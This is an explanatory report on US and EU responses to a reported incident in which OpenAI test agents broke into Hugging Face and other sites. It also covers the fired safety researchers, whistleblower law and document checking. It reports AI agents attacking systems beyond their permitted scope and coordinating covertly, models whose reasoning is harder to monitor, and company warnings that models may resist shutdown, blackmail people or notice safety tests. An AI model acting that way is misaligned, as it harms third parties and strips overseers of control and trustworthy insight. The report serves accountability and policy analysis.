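Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his investigation of OpenAI with a six-page letter on 9 September. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. According to MeriTalk, he also demanded internal policies, training materials, source code, logs, staff communications and the agreements governing the outside reviewers' work.

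Hawley relied on the review for the number of agents and how they had worked together. But his most serious charge was that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. The review can't support that charge because the reviewers had agreed not to look into it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that the evidence for it came from OpenAI's own account of the warning signs.

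Whether OpenAI "knew" depends on which employees count. An internal team had seen agents misbehave in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to the agents in June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents were unaware of the agents' message board at the time and did not see how significant the communication was. The charge that OpenAI knew is strongest for early July. By then, staff had found an internal system so badly compromised that they took it offline. Two days later, the company resumed testing with added restrictions. That decision could have been reckless, or the company could have honestly believed it had solved the problem.

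The difference could matter in court. American hacking law mainly punishes people who deliberately get into a computer without permission, and OpenAI says it did not intend its agents' actions. A prosecutor or regulator would want to see what staff wrote to one another between 5 and 7 July. Hawley's request for communications was broad enough to cover those messages.

Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, asking seven questions with answers due on the 24th. He drew on the review and on a record that OpenAI had not published. Researchers outside the company had found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently from OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website, and they suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal asked when the company found out and why it had said nothing.

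Blumenthal's other evidence was uneven. He linked to an online discussion thread to support his claim that the agents had misused still more websites. He also cited an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. That remark proves very little, but it gave him a good reason to ask for a list of every such incident.

On 10 September, Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would help them judge how safe its models were. He too cited the breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Unlike the other two senators, he asked OpenAI to inform people with the skills to evaluate the information.

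### Complaints about the reviewers

All these lawmakers had read about the review, and several complained about it. Casar described it as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms. Hawley objected that the company had "redacted many important details" about the main model.

The review supports much of Hawley's complaint. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any information that was not already public. METR and Redwood's private report to the company had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30. METR and Redwood said OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the gaps they had pointed out. Hawley's complaint may still be fair, since their conclusions were about the agents' behavior and he also wanted to know about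 the model and the company.

"Hand-picked" is accurate, but these reviewers seem to have been more independent than the term suggests. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services for free in their analysis. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, is hard to portray as loyal to the company, since OpenAI later dismissed three of its own researchers after finding that they had exchanged disappearing messages with him.

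In a footnote, METR and Redwood raised a more serious doubt about their own independence. They wrote that they knew a harsh review might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. But any reviewer who needs a company's permission to investigate, however honest, has the same reason to be gentle, and a legal right to enter would remove it.

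OpenAI replied to the senators through spokesperson Nate Evans, who said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The statement, as quoted by ABC News and in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), did not address the redactions or the choice of reviewers.

However, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood a reason for the dates. The period began when a model first gained administrator access to the internal system and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are sensible for studying the attack but poor for finding out what OpenAI knew, because they leave out May.

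### Did the resignation set the timing?

Hawley's letter came 14 days after the review and one day after Coxon's resignation. One explanation is that the records gave him grounds for an investigation and the resignation determined when he opened it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did the officials cite the warnings of 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 24 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Too early |
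| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood their review | |
| 2 September | Casar rejects OpenAI's reply | Too early |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and colleagues at Anthropic support him | |
| 9 September | Hawley opens an investigation | Yes |
| 9 September | Blumenthal sends seven questions | No |

There is good evidence of why Hawley acted. He wrote that he was acting on "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters, and he mostly demanded records of the breach and of how OpenAI handled it. Coxon had not described any incident, so Hawley could not have learned from Coxon's statement which logs to ask for.

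Hawley did use the warnings, however. Axios reported that he told Altman three Anthropic researchers had said "just this week" that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Kapko attributes that figure only to Evan Hubinger. Hawley said he would look into claims about existential risk as well as the breach. So he or his staff must have written part of the letter after the resignation.

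The timing is harder to judge. If Hawley was going to write within 20 working days of the reports and was equally likely to choose any of those days, he would have had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the day of the resignation or the day after. A coincidence is unlikely, but it would not be extraordinary. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* states that the week's alarm prompted him, while the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, says only that lawmakers "appear" to have been responding to Coxon as well.

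Blumenthal wrote on the same day as Hawley, 9 September, but did not mention Coxon, which suggests another explanation for the timing. The developments he treated as new were a New York Times report of 3 September on the limits of the review, the posts on the German website, and OpenAI's release, also on 3 September, of GPT-6 Astra, which the company admitted was harder to monitor. The letters also came in the week after Labor Day, when work in Washington usually picks up. Any of these could explain why both senators wrote that day.

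The two letters may not be independent, because Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill on AI testing together in 2025 and might have agreed on a date. Six pages of detailed questions are a lot to write in a day, so Hawley's staff had probably begun before Coxon resigned, then added the warnings and perhaps sent the letter sooner than planned. Dated drafts from his office would confirm or refute this.

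Officials did not need the resignation to open a formal investigation, since Alabama had already opened one. The resignation may have brought Hawley's investigation forward by a few days or weeks, and it certainly gave him a larger audience. Other officials openly combined the two kinds of evidence. That September, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI, citing both the incidents at several companies and the warnings from insiders, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

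### A hearing, another subpoena and gaps in the law

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents often work too fast for people to supervise closely, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents. Hawley argued that AI developers should be liable for faulty products, as other manufacturers are. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the senators did not agree on what to do next.

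It isn't clear what OpenAI gave Hawley by 1 October or Casar by 13 November, so it is hard to say how much their letters achieved beyond publicity.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in September. At the end of the month, he sent OpenAI a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

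The same CBS News report mentions that Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. The order would be the fourth step on the scale and the laws the fifth. The summer's incidents probably influenced the order, since it deals with rogue agents, but the report doesn't say what prompted any of these measures.

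A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) says the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. If so, the breach can't have started the investigation, though it may have widened it. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Генпрокурор Калифорнии вручил OpenAI повестку на фоне череды киберинцидентов* (2026), does describe the FTC as expanding its inquiry. It also says OpenAI was spending half a million dollars a day on a review of its agents' actions in Australia, but gives no source for the figure.

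The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but this duty may not have applied. The Next Web notes that it begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, went on sale that summer, so the EU might have a narrower case over that model.

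Hawley's proposal could run into a similar problem, because product liability normally concerns things a company sells, and Hugging Face was not harmed by anything OpenAI had sold. Bonta seems to have anticipated this difficulty. He said developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". He did not name a law that requires this, and his investigation may depend on finding one.

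### A mild concession?

Mother Jones called Hawley's investigation a "mild concession" to growing opposition to the AI industry and doubted that it would lead to meaningful regulation. The magazine thought OpenAI was unlikely to comply because the company's answers to the House had been slow and incomplete. It disclosed that its parent organisation was suing OpenAI over copyright, which gave the magazine a reason to think badly of the company.

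The prediction about compliance may have been too pessimistic. Hawley, unlike Casar, chaired a subcommittee and belonged to the majority party, so ignoring him was riskier for OpenAI. The states had already done more than make requests. Coxon's claims, by comparison, led to no formal investigation.

Mother Jones had a stronger case on regulation. Two months after OpenAI's first disclosure, Congress had passed no law in response, and the hearing did not bring one closer. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and a duty to report incidents, on the day Hawley wrote to it, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The company might have meant it, or it might have preferred to help write the rules while officials were investigating it.

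Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Mother Jones that state AI laws mostly ask companies to write a safety plan and then follow it. An incident record could show that a company had failed even this modest duty. In August, Casar and his colleagues asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. Casar was still asking in September. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so the answer might help Bonta more than anything in the two August reports.

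## What does it cost an insider to hand over documents?

While lawmakers were waiting for OpenAI's incident logs in the autumn of 2026, some of the company's employees presumably had access to them. But few insiders at AI companies are known to have given such records to officials. Most have offered opinions, which carry much less legal risk.

An American company can usually dismiss an employee for saying in public that its technology is dangerous, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. But it seldom has grounds to sue her for saying so, unless she signed a promise not to criticise it, as OpenAI's departing staff once had to. Handing over a document gives the company more grounds to sue. The document may contain a trade secret, which in US law means information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it.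 The design of a model clearly qualifies, and a test result might if it reveals how the model works. Her confidentiality agreement probably covers much more, including ordinary emails, so the company could sue her for breach of contract even if the document contained no trade secret.

An insider who hands over documents is more likely to lose her job, her unvested shares and a good deal of money in legal fees than to go to prison. Stealing a trade secret can bring a ten-year sentence, but prosecutors generally have to prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to profit. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the main federal hacking law doesn't cover people who misuse files they had permission to open. Coxon ran little legal risk because he described only beliefs.

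### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story.

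According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff called in safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected the three of telling Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, about the internal designs of OpenAI's models. On the phones, the staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, on 1 October, the report says, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

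Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for its review of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. So two of the three had helped outsiders produce a record that senators were relying on in September.

OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It did not say publicly what the information was, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI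 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) found its 9 October statement no more specific.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that they were not The Information's source and did not know who was. Balesni had been seeking an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and the three said the article had damaged that work. Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information.

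Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the company gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so outsiders can't tell what it thinks she did wrong.

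The researchers argue that the leak hurt their own cause, which is a fairly good reason to doubt that they leaked to the press. This doesn't rebut OpenAI's narrower charge, since an employee can break the rules on handling information without talking to a journalist. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Korbak calls using them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and if most of his colleagues do it too, finding them on his phone hardly makes a leak more likely. But with the messages gone, investigators lack the record that could best have cleared or incriminated him.

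Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but three unexplained dismissals would make most people cautious. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors' access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

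"Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Greg Casar said on the day the news broke. "What are they hiding?" In a letter of 29 October, he and other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

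If the researchers' account is right, an AI safety researcher can lose her job without leaking anything, just because her work puts her in touch with people she could leak to.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview that June, he added that he had removed anything sensitive and that the company had objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also believed he had angered managers by sending the board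 a memo about weak security.

Balesni and Aschenbrenner both say they removed the secrets before sharing a document. Anyone with the original and shared versions could check this in minutes, but neither OpenAI nor the researchers have published them. An employee in their position would be safer with written approval for the exact text she sends.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report to particular recipients, and a nonprofit such as METR or Redwood is rarely one of them. The table compares the main American and European provisions.

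| Provision | Who it covers | Who may receive the disclosure | Does it protect taking copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity (2016) | Any individual, including contractors | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal | It doesn't say, and it gives no cover for unlawful access |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | It doesn't say |
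| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A supervisor or a public body, including legislators | It doesn't say |
| EU whistleblower directive (2019) | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | An internal channel or a competent authority, and the public in limited cases | Yes, unless getting the document was a crime in itself |
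| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior | It doesn't settle the question |

The **trade-secret immunity** in the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an insider from lawsuits and criminal charges under trade-secret law if she made the disclosure solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but legal can't rely on it. It also doesn't expressly override a confidentiality agreement or forbid the company to fire her.

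The immunity may not spare an insider a lawsuit either. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

Under SB 53, a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, may not count as someone who assesses or manages risk. Korbak probably would have counted, but METR is not on the law's list of recipients. But if an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That burden of proof could decide a case like one Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her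 objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

**New York's RAISE Act**, a law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 had no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. That law is unusually broad because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even where nobody has broken a law. An employee normally has to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, but there are exceptions, for example if she reasonably fears that her employer would destroy evidence.

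The **EU directive** is the clearest on copying. Its preamble says that it protects people who copy documents they may lawfully open, or remove them from the premises, even if their contract forbids it. It would not protect someone who hacked into a colleague's account. Since August 2026 the directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. An insider may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she has good reason to believe that the danger is imminent. But she has to report a breach of EU law, so a general fear is not enough, and an engineer in San Francisco probably could not rely on a European court to protect her job.

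Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in American law. Like the New York law, it would cover dangers that are not illegal. It would give employees six years to bring a claim but not offer rewards like those the SEC pays to people who report securities fraud. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

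Where American statutes don't address copying, judges decide case by case. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court weighed how the employee got the documents, whom she gave them to and why, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy. An employee who takes ten relevant pages to a lawyer therefore stands a better chance than one who downloads a whole folder, but she may wait years for a ruling. Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, copied records and reported the bank to regulators. The bank sued him in 2015, and he won his own case in 2022, with a $1.5 million award.

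### How a recipient checks a document

A committee or newspaper that receives a leaked file first has to establish where it came from. In September 2004 CBS broadcast a story about George W. Bush's service in the National Guard, based on memos it had only as photocopies. Experts questioned the typography within hours, and the man who supplied the memos then admitted lying about how he got them. CBS withdrew the story. Ideally, a recipient would know who wrote the document, on what system, and who has held it since.

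Original files are much stronger evidence than pictures of them. Many email servers attach a cryptographic signature to each message, and a recipient with the complete message file can use the sender's published key to confirm that nobody altered the signed parts. In 2022 The Washington Post asked two experts to examine a copy of a hard drive said to come from Hunter Biden's laptop. They could authenticate at most about 22,000 of its 129,000 emails this way, partly because people had handled the drive carelessly. Internal chat messages usually have no such signature, and a screenshot of one is weak evidence by itself because anyone can fake it in minutes.

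The recipient can judge whether a document is complete by looking for missing page numbers, jumps in a log's timestamps, or replies to messages that aren't included. She can also ask the source for the whole thread, or for a list of what he left out.

A second source is useful only if they saw the original. Two employees who read the same forwarded copy can confirm that it was circulating, but not that it is genuine. Records held by someone else are better. For the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator could compare a leaked OpenAI log with the times Hugging Face's servers recorded for the intrusion. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's new assessors, works under a formal version of this rule. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

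Lastly, the recipient can ask the company directly whether a document is genuine, which leaves less room for evasion than a request for comment. But showing the company the document can expose the source. In 2017 The Intercept sent the NSA a copy of a secret report to check that it was real. Creases on the pages suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. The agency found that six employees had printed it, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. An official can avoid showing the document by describing it in her own words, or by demanding a whole category of records that includes it.

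### What redaction removes

Sources and companies redact documents to protect people or trade secrets, or to withhold dangerous details such as working code for a cyberattack. Each redaction also removes something readers could have checked. Without names and dates, they can't tell whether a warning reached the chief executive or an intern, or whether it came before or after an accident. Nobody can repeat a test if its technical settings are missing.

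Careful redaction limits how much evidence is lost. Replacing a name with "Manager A" still shows that the same person received three warnings. A note that two paragraphs about model design were removed is more informative than an unexplained gap. SB 53 takes a similar approach to the safety documents that companies must publish. A developer that redacts one must describe what kind of information it cut and why, and keep the full text for five years.

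Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But a conclusion without its evidence is close to an expert's opinion, and an official would have to trust Apollo much as she would trust a researcher who resigned.

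Poorly redacted text can be recovered. In January 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a document with black bars over several passages, and reporters revealed the text by copying and pasting it. A file may also carry hidden data about who opened or printed it. Removing that data protects the source but makes the file's origin harder to prove, so an insider might give the original to an official in confidence and let only a cleaned copy circulate.

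### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to guard some records. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. Shortly before the OpenAI dismissals, according to The Free Press Journal, the authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. A log of a break-in may contain stolen passwords, and a biological weapons test may contain instructions that would help a terrorist. Secrecy can also help outside reviewers, since a company that fears leaks will show them less. Anthropic withheld its model designs from METR because it thought they were especially likely to leak.

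Some members of Congress want tighter security too. In September 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders. The suppliers would have 72 hours to disclose anything that posed an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Monitoring that catches a spy copying files could also catch an employee copying them for a senator, so Congress would need to pair such a bill with protection like Grassley's.

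Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reply that companies that police themselves share only what suits them. The three support AI whistleblowers, and Koch also co-wrote the Sayidali article, so the two pieces are not independent. They complain that OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack only after the victim announced it. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI says it had not yet made the connection. Their complaint about the posts on the German website is stronger, because OpenAI kept quiet about them for weeks. Casar and his colleagues had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic directly for records, but did not get everything they requested.

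Many of the dangers of disclosure depend on who receives the record and what it contains. An official with a security clearance can read an attack log without publishing the passwords in it, and a manager's reply to a safety warning seldom contains anything a competitor could use. Confidential disclosure still carries risks, because governments suffer leaks and break-ins, but it is much safer than posting a file online.

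Model designs are the hardest case. The technique that The Information described was commercially valuable to OpenAI and, if the report was right, made Astra's reasoning harder for people to check. The dismissed researchers thought that publishing the story had done harm, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that Astra is harder to monitor, so a company can disclose a design's effect without disclosing the design. But an official would still need to see the design to determine whether OpenAI could have avoided that effect.

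## Which undisclosed documents would give officials grounds to act?

AI companies have admitted that their products could be extremely dangerous, so another leaked document might seem to add little. Anthropic made the longest such admission in October 2026, when it registered to sell shares to the public. A company doing this must warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt its business, and Anthropic's warnings filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used 38 pages for its warnings, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

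Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a draft in which the company acknowledged that models may notice its safety tests, which limits what those tests can show.

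An official who ignored a company's own statement that AI could threaten humanity is unlikely to act on a leaked memo that makes the same general point. But companies going public usually list many risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these lists are a poor guide to which dangers are close. Anthropic wrote mostly about what could happen rather than what its staff had already seen.

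The difference between something that might happen and something that already has can matter in court. In July 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency alleged that for more than two years Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, when it knew that Cambridge Analytica already had. A leaked document is therefore most useful when it shows that a particular thing happened and that the company knew by a particular date.

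### What companies still keep to themselves

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the public learns much less about tests of models that a company keeps for its own use. The insiders who spoke to Axios in November also said that some unreleased models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nobody has published the results they described.

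Raw incident logs are almost as hard to get, as Greg Casar found when he asked OpenAI for them in August. Companies also redact the safety documents they publish, and a redacted passage might contain a trade secret or a result that would worry an official.

The most valuable undisclosed records are probably discussions of whether to continue after a warning sign. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic does not publish the arguments on each side. At OpenAI, the equivalent records would be the messages staff exchanged before resuming testing on 7 July.

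Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic's draft gave no figure for safety spending, although the company separately said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. An internal budget would show whether that week was typical.

### Which laws could a document trigger?

California's SB 53 gives the state attorney general the most direct grounds to act. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. An official could compare a leaked record with what the company published or filed, and any mismatch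 might be a violation.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the law gives no power to stop a model. Anthropic reported $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), or about $1 million every 12 minutes. The law also defines incidents narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

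**The European Commission** has stronger powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer and test its models. If a developer breaks the rules or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A maximum fine based on Anthropic's 2026 revenue would exceed $1 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A leaked test result could give it a reason to investigate, but these powers may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

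American consumer-protection law forbids companies from misleading reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It can demand records and order the company to change its practices, but it usually can't impose a fine until the company breaks an order.

An FTC order can require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos, after the FTC alleged that it had misled those users. That case depended on the data used to build the models, so it does not show that the FTC could make a company delete a model for being dangerous. OpenAI could also argue that few ChatGPT customers knew or cared what it had said about monitoring unreleased models.

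State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won the office from Republicans in five more states in November. This may matter because Trump appointees run the FTC.

**Securities law** became more relevant to Anthropic on 19 November, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a falsehood or omission in the registration documents if it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC can investigate, seek fines and ask a court to bar executives from running public companies, but it has no power to halt a model.

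The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out in September that Anthropic's officers and directors would have to sign the filing. Until then, the company had been able to talk about extinction at little legal risk.

Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time in early trading on 24 November, the day Axios published its report, according to International Business Times UK. Lawyers for investors often use a price drop as evidence that new information was material. This drop would be weak evidence, because Moran had already described AI shares losing momentum over the preceding weeks.

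Some contradictions would embarrass a company without being illegal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a listing-day message in which Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that Anthropic's systems were safe. An email in which an executive rushed a release would look bad beside that promise, but courts often treat such broad assurances as too vague to mislead investors. A lie would be much easier to prove if a company claimed that a model had passed a test and the test record showed that the model had failed.

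Private lawsuits offer another route. Moran mentions a coalition of advocacy groups that is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Internal documents could help to prove or disprove that the developers knew of the danger, and if the case goes far enough, the court can order the companies to produce more.

### The Frontier Act

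Legislators did not write any of these American laws to stop a dangerous model, and in June the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 instead. The Frontier Act would create a power to stop dangerous models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to deaths, injuries or damage above the same threshold as in SB 53. The model would have to do this by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or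 by evading human control. "Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the facts, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

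A leaked document could supply part of the factual basis for an order. If it showed that a company's staff had predicted a particular kind of harm, for instance, the company could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The bill would also create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The under secretary in charge would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review others. An insider's report might therefore get no more attention than State Farm's list of tyre failures got in 1998. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, released in June, included whistleblower protections. Trahan's summary of the July bill does not list any.

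Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

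One of those changes concerns state law. The July version would have stopped states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended this as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, several analysts noticed that the bill would override state laws before the federal system was in place. A document leaked during that gap might have given officials no grounds to act under state or federal law.

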